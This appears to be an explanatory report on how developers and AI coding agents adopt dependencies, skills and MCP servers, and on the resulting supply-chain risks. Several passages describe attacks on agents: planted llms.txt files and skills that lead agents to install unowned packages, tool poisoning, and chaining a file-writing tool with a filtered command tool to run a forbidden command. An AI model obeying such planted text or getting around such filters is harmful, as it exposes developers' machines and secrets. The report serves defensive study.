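A *lock file*, which records the exact version of every package, including indirect ones, works much better. About 44% of the GitHub projects in the sample had saved one with their code. A lock file protects only the project that has it, though, because npm ignores the lock files of the packages the project installs.

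### When to update

Updating quickly fixes known vulnerabilities sooner, but it also makes a developer one of the first to install a malicious release. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack on the npm package axios. On March 31, 2026, attackers used a compromised npm account to publish malicious versions that installed a program giving them remote access to the victim's machine. Developers who updated before these versions were removed risked installing them.

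Suppose a project's dependencies receive 20 security fixes a year, and one dependency also has a poisoned release that the registry removes after two days. The middle column below shows the total number of days that flaws stay open after their fixes are available. Two flaws open on the same day count as two days.

| Wait before each update | Days of exposure to fixed flaws, per year | Installs the poisoned release |
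|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Yes |
| 7 days | 140 | No |
| 86 days | 1,720 | No |

Waiting a week avoids the poisoned release. Waiting 86 days, close to the median in the Maven study, adds 1,580 days of exposure and in this example gives no further protection. It would help only if a poisoned release went unnoticed for more than a week, which does happen. Earlier research cited by He, Vasilescu and Kästner found that malicious packages took 209 days on average to be reported and removed. But obscure packages may account for much of that average, and a poisoned release of a package as popular as axios should be noticed sooner.

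If a poisoned release and an exploited flaw would do equal damage, waiting the week is worthwhile when the yearly chance that it blocks a poisoned release is more than 140 times the daily chance that someone exploits any one open flaw. That threshold is 0.14% a year if the daily chance is 1 in 100,000, and 14% if it is 1 in 1,000.

Developers could install security fixes immediately and wait a week before installing other releases. This is probably better than using the same rule for every release, but attackers often disguise malicious releases as small bug fixes, so a developer needs some evidence that a fix is real before skipping the wait.

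Fast updating also does nothing about flaws that nobody has reported. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first release of a flawed version and the publication of the flaw. A delay of 86 days is short by comparison, but by then attackers may be able to read about the flaw as well.

### Whether an outdated package is dangerous

Many known flaws don't threaten a particular project, so ignoring an update can be reasonable. *Original Sin of npm* reports that 21.6% of about 1.08 million npm packages have a known flaw somewhere among their dependencies. Counts like this depend on which versions are present, but a program may never run the flawed part of a package. He, Vasilescu and Kästner cite research showing that many flaws are hard to exploit in practice.

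Some of the developers who answered Kula and colleagues made the same argument. Two said they used the library only for testing. A third said the flaw concerned encrypted connections, which the project didn't use the library for. A fourth complained that keeping up with security flaws was a full-time job and added, "In most cases they don't apply."

These developers may well be right about their own projects, but they were explaining why they had not updated, and nobody checked their claims. Eleven of the 16 projects updated after the researchers contacted them, which suggests that many of the developers thought updating was worthwhile once they knew. Some old flaws also cause great harm. As Rahman and colleagues recall, attackers stole customer records from the credit agency Equifax in 2017 through an outdated version of Apache Struts, a package for building websites. The number of outdated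 packages overstates the danger, but these studies don't show by how much, because the researchers measured exposure and didn't try to attack the projects.

The argument doesn't work for poisoned releases, because an install script can do harm even if the program never uses the package. A poisoned release of a package used only for testing can steal the developer's keys, even though a flaw in the same package may be harmless.

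### What the records leave out

An old pinned version may reflect caution, neglect or the tool's default setting, and the dependency file doesn't show which. In the Maven study, about 42% of the updates had no linked request or discussion that might have explained them. A project that looks up to date may not be well maintained. *MALTA* (2026) points out that a dependency can seem current because its authors have stopped releasing new versions.

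Nearly all of this evidence comes from public code, often from the more popular or active projects. Kula and colleagues included only projects with more than 100 recorded changes, and the GitHub projects in the pinning study were among the top 1% by stars. Companies' private code could be in better shape because some employers require approval for new packages, or in worse shape because outsiders can't see what is out of date.

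The records also don't show whether anyone read the code before adopting it, since the change to the dependency file can be the same either way. Developers are unlikely to read everything carefully when the median project has 150 indirect packages, but they may still have read the one package that mattered.

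## Repository records of what coding agents add, and how closely it is reviewed

A coding agent often chooses the package and version, and the developer accepts or rejects the result. Some of this happens in public on GitHub, where contributors propose code changes as *pull requests*. Other people can read and comment on a pull request before a project maintainer merges or rejects it.

Most of the research draws on *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a collection of 932,791 pull requests that OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code had written by August 1, 2025. For a subset of 33,596 pull requests, from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars, the collection also includes the reviews, comments and changed lines.

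Researchers identify these pull requests by marks the agents leave. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) looked, for example, for Devin's GitHub account and for a line naming Claude as co-author. Agent work without such a mark is counted as human, so the human comparison groups probably contain some of it. Codex wrote 64% of the 9,428 agent pull requests that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected from popular Python projects, and those projects merged 90% of Codex's pull requests but only 38% of Devin's. An average across agents therefore mostly describes Codex as it was in 2025.

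### Which versions agents choose

Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 changes to dependency files in the AIDev subset and in 6,618 human pull requests from the same collection. For each dependency a pull request added or updated, they checked whether the chosen version had a flaw that was already public on that day. Agents chose such a version in 2.5% of cases and humans in 1.6%.

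A major upgrade, such as from version 1 to version 2, can break the program that uses the package, so developers tend to put it off. Of the flawed versions that agents chose, 36.8% needed a major upgrade, compared with 12.9% of those that people chose. The last three rows below convert the counts to common units.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
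| Versions with a known flaw | 924 | 659 |
| Flawed versions that need a major upgrade | 340 | 85 |
| Flawed, per 10,000 dependencies | 246 | 164 |
| Flawed and needing a major upgrade, per 10,000 dependencies | 90 | 21 |
| Flawed, per 1,000 pull requests | 28 | 100 |

For every 10,000 dependencies chosen, agents pick 82 more flawed versions than people do, and 69 of those 82 need a major upgrade. Excluding versions that need a major upgrade, the rates of flawed choices are almost equal, at about 1.6% for agents and 1.4% for people. So the agents' problem seems to be mainly that they sometimes choose a much older generation of the package.

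Models learn about packages from text that stops at some date, which would explain this. In *An AI Skill for Skeptical Dependency Management* (2026), a developer describes Claude pinning packages to versions that were current two years earlier. Leaving the version out doesn't always help. Microsoft's *Your agent just scaffolded a project from 2020* (2026) describes an agent that ran a project-creation tool without naming a version. The package manager picked the newest release compatible with the machine's JavaScript software, which produced a project with a structure from 2020 and no error message.

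The comparison reverses in the last row of the table, which gives the rate per pull request. People brought in more than three times as many flawed versions per pull request as agents did, because their pull requests in this sample changed almost ten dependencies each, compared with fewer than two for agents. The rate per dependency is better for judging how well agents choose, while the rate per pull request is closer to the number of flawed versions a project takes on with each merge.

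People also removed many more flaws than agents did. Their changes fixed 1,975 and introduced 659, while the agents' changes fixed 826 and introduced 924. Presumably some of the human pull requests were deliberate security updates, while nobody had asked most of the agents for one. Singla and colleagues don't know whether agents and people did similar tasks, and they offer the human figures only as context.

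Agents and people hardly differ on the most serious flaws. Singla and colleagues' counts work out to about 77 critical flaws per 10,000 dependencies for agents and 76 for people. People are a low standard, though, given how long they leave old versions in place. A safe version already existed for 87% of the flawed versions that agents chose, so a lookup at the time would have avoided the problem in most cases.

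### How often agents add a package at all

Twist and Zhang (2026), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, studied 26,760 pull requests in four programming languages from the same subset and formed a more favorable impression. About 29.5% of the pull requests imported a library, either an existing package or one built into the language. Only 345 (1.3%) added a new dependency to the project. Together, these added 2,128 packages, many of them in a few pull requests that set up whole new projects, and 75% of the additions specified a version.

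The two results are compatible because the 1.3% is a share of pull requests, while Singla and colleagues' 2.5% is a share of dependency choices, including updates to packages the project already had. An agent can rarely add packages and still choose badly when it does. Specifying a version does not guarantee a safe choice either. Twist and Zhang's study counts an agent as careful if it writes an exact version from memory, even though that version may be two years old and flawed. A loose requirement such as "1.0 or later" also counts as specifying a version, although it doesn't fix an exact one.

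The underlying counts are harder to reconcile. Singla and colleagues' percentages imply that agents added roughly 24,000 dependencies, more than ten times Twist and Zhang's total, even though Twist and Zhang's sample covers 80% of the same pull requests. Counting rules may explain some of the gap, for instance if a package is counted once for each dependency file that lists it. But Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in only nine of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, which seems very low for languages whose developers use so many small packages. Twist and Zhang's software may have missed some, so 1.3% is probably an underestimate.

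### Names that models invent

Unlike an outdated package, a hallucinated one doesn't exist until somebody registers its name. Security researchers call it *slopsquatting* when an attacker does this.

Spracklen and colleagues designed the standard test for invented package names, and *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) describes and repeats it. Spracklen's team gave 16 models from 2023 and 2024 programming questions, split evenly between Python and JavaScript. About half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. The team extracted every package name in an install command or an import from 576,000 answers and compared it with a list of the names on PyPI or npm. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), 19.7% of the recommended packages did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and the models invented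 205,474 different names.

Churilov put the same questions to five models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and checked the package names against the live registries in November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the names were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. DeepSeek V3.2, the open model, did about as well as the others, so the large gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least among the strongest models.

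The commercial models may not have improved much. Churilov's earlier drafts reported rates about a quarter higher, partly because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in code, and the drafts counted some correct code names as invented. Spracklen and colleagues' figures presumably include some of the same mistakes. Under the drafts' method, the 2026 models had rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, similar to the 5.2% average for commercial models in 2024.

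All five models worked from memory, without tools. A coding agent can look up a package name or try to install it. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails, and the agent sees the error and tries something else. This wastes a little time but does no harm.

There is little evidence on how often agents with such tools still invent package names. *Slopsquatting*, by the security company TrendAI, compares plain models with coding agents. TrendAI gave the models 100 web development tasks, then ran the agents by hand on the ten that had produced the most invented names. Agents that could search the web invented about half as many names. Cursor, connected to three MCP servers that checked packages as it worked, invented the fewest but still invented some. Ten tasks is a small test, and choosing the ones where the models did worst favors the agents. Some of those results were presumably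 bad luck, so the same models would probably have done better on a second try.

Models are also poor at correcting a developer who names a package that doesn't exist. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user asked for help with an imaginary npm package called dotenv-vault-lite, and 16 of 17 models answered as if it existed. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, settings and a security tip. One model attributed another imaginary package to Microsoft, which gives the developer a reason not to check.

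Checking that a package exists stops being useful once an attacker registers the name, because the lookup then succeeds and the attacker's package looks like any other. The lookup can also succeed because a harmless package has that name. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had listed as invented and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats text tables and was last released in 2012, while the one the developer wants is `tabula-py`. A useful check must establish whether the package is the right one, which means returning to the older questions of who maintains it and who uses it.

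### When somebody registers an invented name

Of the 2,282 invented package names that Churilov tracked, 25 (1.1%) had been registered within about six months. One of the 25 had carried malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers also register names to keep them from attackers. It isn't certain that the attacker chose the malicious name because models suggest it. Models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the test, and those are obvious targets for attackers if the registries ever release them.

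If 3% of answers contain an invented package name and someone registers 1% of those names within six months, roughly three answers in 10,000 point to a package registered after a model invented its name. Most of those packages may be harmless. But an attacker would choose names that models repeat often, and all five models had 104 invented names in common, so the average understates what a deliberate attack could achieve.

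The best-documented case involves skills. In January 2026, Eriksen reported in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* on registering react-codeshift, an npm package name that no one had ever registered, although 237 GitHub projects already contained instructions for agents to install it. The empty package soon had downloads, some of them from agents. Eriksen's employer, the security company Aikido, traced the name to one batch of 47 skills written by a language model, which had apparently blended two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Developers then spread the mistake through an old habit, copying the skills from project to project without checking the command.

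TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes a larger test in August, in which researchers searched 6,214 web domains for llms.txt files, which sites use to describe themselves to AI agents. The files on 120 domains pointed to packages or web addresses that nobody owned. The researchers registered some of them and put up packages that sent them a signal when installed. A machine at a Fortune 500 company installed one within an hour, and a few dozen more machines followed. Some of the missing names were probably invented, and others were typing errors or abandoned packages, but the agents installed them anyway.

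### How closely people review agents' changes

A pull request is a better place to catch a bad choice than a permission prompt, because the reviewer can see all the changed lines and doesn't have to answer within seconds. To measure how often people review pull requests, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, added human pull requests from the same projects and months to the AIDev subset. They then counted the merged pull requests that no person other than the author had commented on or reviewed.

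| Who opened the pull request | Merged | No comment or review from another person | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's own account | 4,751 | 1.7% | 2.4 days |
| A developer working with an agent | 19,263 | 79.0% | 0.4 days |
| A developer alone | 140,042 | 19.8% | 3.1 days |

The first row shows that the 79% depends partly on whose account opened the pull request. When an agent opens one from its own account, the developer who gave it the task counts as another person, so a single comment from that developer registers as a review. When the developer opens it, their own reading of the code isn't recorded, though they may have gone through every line in the agent's window beforehand. The 79% does show that no second person left a comment, which was much rarer for human work.

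Gao and colleagues also found that agent-assisted pull requests got the least review when they came from developers who had written none of the project's existing code. Projects merged these pull requests in about four hours on average, and 87% had no outside comment. Many of these developers may already have contributed under another username, since the study did not link multiple usernames belonging to one person. A merge within hours and without discussion also looks more like someone approving their own changes than the more alarming case of a maintainer accepting a stranger's code with little review.

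The habit of merging agents' pull requests without human review may also have been temporary. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed a different set of GitHub projects for longer. In mid-2025, when the AIDev collection ends, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to 14%, the usual rate for human pull requests. Agents' pull requests still merged several times faster than human ones and with less discussion. In 40% of cases, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human work.

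Agarwal and colleagues warn that whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. They also cite research by Yu and colleagues that found the opposite trend, with individual reviewers approving more and commenting less over time. Both trends could be real if projects were starting to require reviews while reviewers were becoming less thorough.

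*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison in which the typical pull request had no comments on any line of code, whether a human or an agent wrote it. When reviewers do engage with AI-written code, they seem to work harder than on human code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds than human code. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) summarizes a study of 567 Claude Code pull requests, in which projects accepted 84% but changed almost half of those before merging. A large share of agent code therefore seems to be merged directly, while a smaller share takes extra effort.

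### Security problems that get through

Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, used language models to search 4,022 agent pull requests for *security smells*, patterns in code that suggest a risk, and found at least one in 38.9% of them. Their poster explains that they included only changes to high-risk files, such as build settings, shell scripts and files of secrets, so the rate for all agent pull requests must be lower. The abstract presents the figure simply as a share of agent-generated pull requests.

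About 82% of the smells concerned the supply chain, mostly installations without a fixed version and version labels that the publisher can later point at different code. Human developers routinely do this too, and the agents reproduce the habit in the files that build and release software. Sakib and colleagues give no human rate for comparison, so their results don't show whether agents are worse than people.

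Leaked secrets are more serious. Sakib and colleagues found 74 genuine passwords and keys in the pull requests. People added 50 and agents added 24, so a developer who reviews only the agent's lines would miss most of the leaks. The researchers write that existing checks missed 60 of the 74 (81%) before the code was merged. But a chart on their poster labels those 60 "silently removed", so somebody may have noticed some of them and deleted them without comment. Any deleted secrets were still exposed, because anyone could have copied them from the public record in the meantime. Automated tools reported the other 14, so human reviewers appear to have reported none.

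It is less clear whether agents' code is worse overall. In the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, a security scanner flagged vulnerabilities in commits written almost entirely by an agent at about 3.8 times the rate for human-only commits. Where the developer and the agent had both written a substantial part, the rate was about 1.2 times the human-only rate. Developers who write some of the code themselves may catch more mistakes, or they may work on more carefully run projects. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with as many human ones and found that the agents' pull requests were no more likely to introduce bugs, and in some comparisons less likely.

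These results don't necessarily conflict. Studies of this kind generally identify a bug by its later repair, so they miss bugs that nobody noticed. A security hole can remain in a working program for years without prompting a repair, while a scanner flags it at once, along with some safe code.

### Whether the tasks were just easy

Agents' changes may be merged quickly only because agents get easy jobs that need little review, such as correcting spelling in documentation. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers working with agents mainly pick "low-hanging fruit". Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' results support this explanation, since agents mostly did repetitive, well-structured work and projects accepted narrow, clearly defined changes more readily.

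This probably accounts for much of the difference in speed. It explains the change over time that Agarwal and colleagues found less well, because the tasks would have had to become much harder within a few months for reviews to return to the human rate. New rules or a different mix of projects seem at least as likely. A proper test would compare agent and human changes of the same size and type in the same project and count the same people as reviewers, but neither study does this.

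Adding a package is easy but can be dangerous. It takes one line in a dependency file, and the line looks the same whether the version is current, outdated or published by an attacker. Reviewers may be somewhat aware of this risk. In Twist and Zhang's data, projects merged 65.5% of the Python pull requests that added a dependency, compared with 76% of all Python pull requests, and the gap was similar for C#. But the pull requests that added dependencies were probably larger too, so reviewers may have been objecting to something else.

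## Measurements of skill and tool-server marketplaces

Developers can write their own skills and MCP servers, but public marketplaces offer tens of thousands made by strangers. Researchers have downloaded these listings in bulk to see how much attention they get and how many look dangerous.

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied ClawHub, the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. People use OpenClaw for many things besides programming, but its skills have the same form as those for coding agents.

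### Fast growth and little public feedback

ClawHub had 33,399 listings on March 20, 2026 and 65,175 on June 22. Xiong and Zhang reconstructed the March figure from incomplete data, but four ways of counting gave nearly the same growth. In the three weeks after June 22, the net gain fell from about 350 listings a day to about 130.

Most of these skills are too new to have a track record. About 63% of the June listings dated from March or April, so a developer would learn almost nothing from the standard package check for a release in the past 12 months.

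Downloads are concentrated on a minority of skills. The top 10% received 46.93% of all downloads, and the least popular half received 18.79%. Skills in that half still averaged about 360 downloads each, and the median skill had 515. Probably only some of these downloads came from people who wanted to use the skill, since crawlers and mirrors also download files.

Few users leave public feedback. About 77.86% of listings had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had a comment. ClawHub stopped showing the text of comments during the study, so developers could no longer read even those. Someone who reads a listing carefully and finds nothing wrong may leave no feedback, so a lack of feedback doesn't prove that nobody checked, but it gives the next developer no way to learn from any checks that were made.

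### What counts as privileged access

Xiong and Zhang found signs of privileged access in 85.06% of the 64,324 skills whose text they could read. They used twelve rules, each for one kind of access, such as running commands, reaching the network, reading login details or deleting data. Each rule checks the skill's header for a declaration and, if there is none, searches the text for patterns that suggest that access. Text patterns produced 99.7% of the matches.

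The patterns are broad. A block of shell commands counts as a sign of running commands, and a web address counts as a sign of network access, so a skill may match simply because it links to its documentation. Signs of running commands appeared in 58% of readable skills and signs of network access in 57%, making them the two most common, while only 1.6% showed signs of destructive actions. Xiong and Zhang have not yet checked the patterns against human labels.

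Even a correct match isn't evidence of malice. The thumbnail skill described earlier has to run a script and read and write files, so a harmless version would match several rules.

Developers can't easily find out what access a skill will use before they install it. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp, in July and August 2026. A skill's author can list tools in the header, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header did so, and 457 of those lists left out something the skill could do. The list also doesn't restrict the skill. In Claude Code, it suspends permission prompts for the named tools until the user's next message.

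### How well the scanners work

ClawHub runs three automatic scanners on its listings. One uses a language model to read the skill, a static analyzer searches the files for suspicious patterns, and VirusTotal collects the verdicts of dozens of antivirus programs.

All three scanners gave a usable result for 61,990 listings. They disagreed on whether to flag the skill in 23,702 of these (38%), and all three flagged only 446.

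To find out which scanners were right, Xiong and Zhang had two people with software security experience label 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. After discussing their disagreements, the reviewers decided that 69 skills raised a definite concern that a person should look into. *Sensitivity*, the share of such skills that a scanner flags, was 61.06% for the language model, 25.11% for VirusTotal and 21.67% for the static analyzer.

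The 180 skills came from a pool of 276, and the researchers weighted their results to represent the whole pool. Their published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 warranted a flag. The approximate counts below follow from the same rates.

| Scanner | Skills flagged | Flags deserved | False alarms | Deserving skills missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 97 | 65 | 32 | 42 |
| Static analyzer | 31 | 23 | 8 | 84 |
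| VirusTotal | 53 | 27 | 26 | 80 |
| At least one of the three | 122 | 70 | 52 | 37 |

Using the other two scanners alongside the language model catches about five more skills but causes about 20 more false alarms. Even a skill that passes all three isn't clearly safe, because the reviewers would have flagged about a quarter of the skills that pass.

The pool contains less than half a percent of the listings that all three scanners covered. It includes only skills whose latest version exactly matched an archive from March 20, so it leaves out everything that authors published or updated later. The rates may be quite different for the rest of ClawHub. They also depend on the reviewers' threshold, which was low enough to flag more than a third of the pool.

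The scanners flag different skills partly because they check for different things. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, analyzed 67,453 ClawHub skills from the end of May. They work for the foundation behind OpenClaw and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, a scanner that checks for excessive or undisclosed powers. ClawHub rated 206 skills "malicious". VirusTotal had flagged 73% of these and SkillSpector 7%. Among the skills ClawHub rated "suspicious", SkillSpector had flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%.

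An antivirus program can recognize a known password stealer in a skill's files, but it wouldn't be expected to flag a home automation skill that accepts remote commands without disclosing it. These figures don't show which scanner is more accurate, because ClawHub's verdicts come from a language model that is given the scanners' results.

ClawHub labeled 37.8% of skills "suspicious." At that rate, developers who use many skills will see the label often and may learn to ignore it, as they do with permission prompts.

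### Why estimates of risky skills differ

Published estimates of "risky" skills range from under 1% to 85%, largely because researchers count different things. A *privileged* skill can do something consequential, such as running commands. A *vulnerable* skill has an exploitable weakness, and a *malicious* skill is meant to do harm. For example, a backup skill that uploads files is privileged. It is also vulnerable if it downloads an unpinned package, but it is malicious only if its author means to steal the files.

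| What researchers counted | Study | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of at least one kind of privileged access | Xiong and Zhang | 64,324 | 85% |
| At least one consequential capability | Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | 70% |
| Medium or higher exposure, or a specific risk | Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | 49% |
| "Suspicious" verdict from ClawHub | Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 38% |
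| At least one vulnerability pattern | Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | 26% |
| Apparent malicious intent | Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | 5.4% |
| High-severity vulnerability pattern | Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | 5.2% |
| "Malicious" verdict from ClawHub | Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 0.3% |

Liu and colleagues collected skills in December 2025 and used "vulnerability" for malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, so an unpinned dependency was enough for a skill to count as vulnerable. Detection errors probably don't explain much of the gap between their 26% and the other estimates. In a hand-labeled sample, 86.7% of their detector's reports were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the true share is about 27%, because the false alarms and missed skills nearly cancel out.

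Pandey and colleagues measured capability, exposure and intent separately in the same skills. Four in five of the skills with high or critical exposure showed no sign of malicious intent. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were attack tools offered openly, which a security tester may have good reason to want. The 5.4% figure therefore overstates the share of skills that would deceive the person who installs them.

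The scan's count could also be too low. The researchers read 140 randomly chosen "benign" skills in full and found no missed threats, but the miss rate could still be as high as about 2.1%. At that rate, the scan would have missed about 125 skills, more than a third of the 338 it found. The researchers' company also built the scanner, and nobody outside the company has tested the results.

A skill can look suspicious only because the scanner sees it in isolation. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub for *Context Matters*. Individual scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of the skills they examined. The researchers then had a language model compare each of 2,887 flagged skills with the rest of its GitHub project. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

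Many of the original flags were probably false alarms, such as a flag on a deployment skill for using login details in a deployment project. But an attacker can write a project description to match a malicious skill, and the model was given only a few hundred lines of each project. The researchers also left out ClawHub, which doesn't link its skills to GitHub projects. The 0.52% is a share of the flagged cases with a linked GitHub project, not the share of all skills that are malicious.

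Malicious skills probably make up between a fraction of a percent and a few percent of listings. If 1% were malicious, a developer who installed ten at random would have about a 10% chance of getting at least one, and at 5% the chance would be about 40%. Developers don't choose at random, so the real risk depends on how well they choose.

### Flaws in MCP servers

Most of the research on MCP servers looks for accidental flaws. For *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 10,121 servers between April and July 2025 and searched their code with a program that combines a language model with conventional code analysis. The program produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws. About 9,100 concerned access control flaws, such as letting a caller open files it shouldn't, and about 8,700 concerned injection flaws, such as letting a caller run commands through an ordinary input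 field.

Many of the reported vulnerabilities would be severe if real, because a server that runs any command it receives puts everything in the developer's account at risk. The researchers used an isolated machine to try to reproduce all 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers, and succeeded with 124 (83%).

About 31% of the full set of reports involved a combination of tools. In one example, a server has one tool that refuses dangerous commands such as `rm`, which deletes files, and another that writes files. An attacker can use the second tool to save the forbidden command in a script, then have the first tool run the script. A developer who approves each action separately could easily miss the attack, since writing a file and running a script are both routine.

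The reports don't show what share of servers have flaws, because one server can have many reports. The 100 sampled servers averaged 1.5 reports each, compared with 2.7 in the full collection, so they may not be typical. Liu and colleagues cite early research that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers and tool poisoning, which usually means hostile instructions in a tool's description, in 5.5%. To exploit an accidental flaw, an attacker still has to get the agent to call the tool, most likely through prompt injection.

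### From tools that read to tools that act

In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, sorted 177,436 tools on public MCP servers by whether they read data, reason about it or change something. Tools that change something, for example by editing files or sending email, grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. They make up only 36% of the available tools, so developers download them disproportionately often.

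General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, account for most of the growth. These tools are risky because an agent that browses the open web is more likely to encounter hostile instructions and can use the same tool to carry them out.

Developers seem to favor servers from known companies. Servers that marketplaces label as official account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads Stein counted, but fewer than 5% of the tools. Outside that group, a developer may be adopting code that its publisher has barely read, since the share of new servers showing clear signs of AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

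Many applications give users little control over a server's tools once it is connected. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 applications that use MCP servers, most of them AI assistants. Only 37.2% required the user to approve a tool call before it ran. In 20% of the applications, users could neither approve calls nor limit which tools were available, so their last chance to control a server's tools was when they decided whether to connect it.

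### Unpinned servers and copied skills

A project often lists its MCP servers in a settings file, along with the command that starts each one. A typical command is `npx -y @scope/server`, which tells npm to download and run a package without specifying a version. The newest release can then run the next time the agent starts, although npm may reuse a copy already on the machine.

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such commands in 2,660 public projects with agent settings. It found at least one unpinned server package in 260 projects, or 24.5% of the 1,063 that had any MCP settings. The rate among projects that could have pinned something is probably higher, since some servers run remotely and have no package version to pin. Even when a project pins a server, the server's own dependencies can still change, as with any npm package.

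Skills are worse on this count. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,830 of the 2,871 skills that declared a dependency (99%) left at least one unpinned, so fully pinned skills are rare. But the figure exaggerates the gap between skills and servers, because a skill with ten dependencies counts even if its author pinned nine.

Kapner and colleagues also found settings that approved broad classes of commands in advance, such as anything run with Python, in only 2.5% of projects. Such rules are far more common in Anthropic's usage logs. Developers probably keep most of them in unpublished personal settings, so public projects show little of what developers allow on their own machines.

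When developers copy a skill into a project, they rarely maintain it as a dependency. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) compared 23,199 skills in GitHub projects with those on skills.sh, a large public registry. It matched 3,709 (16%) to a registry skill, and 70% of those were nearly word-for-word copies. Developers never modified 53% of the copied skills after adding them and rarely brought in later changes from the originals.

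The other 84% had no match, mostly because developers seem to have written them for their own projects. But the method missed renamed or heavily rewritten copies, so 16% is a minimum. It also covers only skills saved with a project's code, so it misses those that many developers install for their own use.

A copied skill, like a copied forum snippet, does not automatically receive fixes or malicious updates. But if its instructions include installing a package without a specified version, the code the agent installs can still change.

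Copying a skill from a marketplace carries a different risk when the marketplace only links to the skill's GitHub project. If the owner renames or deletes the GitHub account, a stranger may be able to register the old name and publish something else at the same address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills exposed this way, one with 2,032 downloads, and reserved the account names to keep attackers out. ClawHub largely avoids the problem by storing the skills itself.

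### What popularity counts can show

Marketplaces encourage developers to rely on popularity. *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) points out that skills.sh ranks skills by usage but warns that it can't guarantee their quality or security.

Popularity appears to be a weak guide to safety. Holzbauer and colleagues found that at least one scanner flagged 19.3% of the skills on skills.sh, 16.2% of those with more than 1,000 installs, and 21.4% of those in projects with more than 1,000 stars. Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 4.6% of the least downloaded ClawHub skills they sampled and 2.0% of the most downloaded. They found no clear trend on skillsmp, which shows stars. On both marketplaces, the more popular skills were somewhat more likely to carry risk, probably because skills that do more attract more users.

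Popular skills don't necessarily last, either. Of about 31,000 ClawHub skills that already existed on March 20, only 465 disappeared between June and July, but those tended to have more downloads than the ones that stayed. The records don't show whether ClawHub or their authors removed them.

Download counts also differ from the number of installs. Stein notes that a download count can rise when a developer sets up the same server on a new virtual machine, but not when a program uses a saved copy or a company's private mirror. The count doesn't show whether the agent ever called the tool. ClawHub counts installs separately, but Xiong and Zhang left that count out of their analysis because it misses too many installs.

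Downloads on ClawHub may be concentrated because developers choose skills by their download counts, as many say they do with packages. It could also be that good skills would attract more downloads even if nobody could see the counts. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to vary the count that developers see and record which skills they install.

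## Incidents that exploited adoption habits

Attackers have already acted on the idea that developers trust high counts. They have also imitated familiar names, planted text files for agents to read, and published "improved" copies of popular skills. Of five cases that came to light between June and November 2026, four were real attacks and one was a security company's demonstration using a harmless skill.

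### A familiar name in the usual marketplace

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, runs a marketplace that offers other companies' extensions, including Anthropic's extension for Claude Code. On October 29, an attacker put altered copies of that extension into the marketplace. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, developers could download them for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time.

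The compromised Claude Code extension's name and publisher looked right, so a developer had no obvious reason to suspect it. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, before the developer had used it. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, notes that an editor extension has the same permissions as the editor and its user, so it can reach local files, source code and developer tools.

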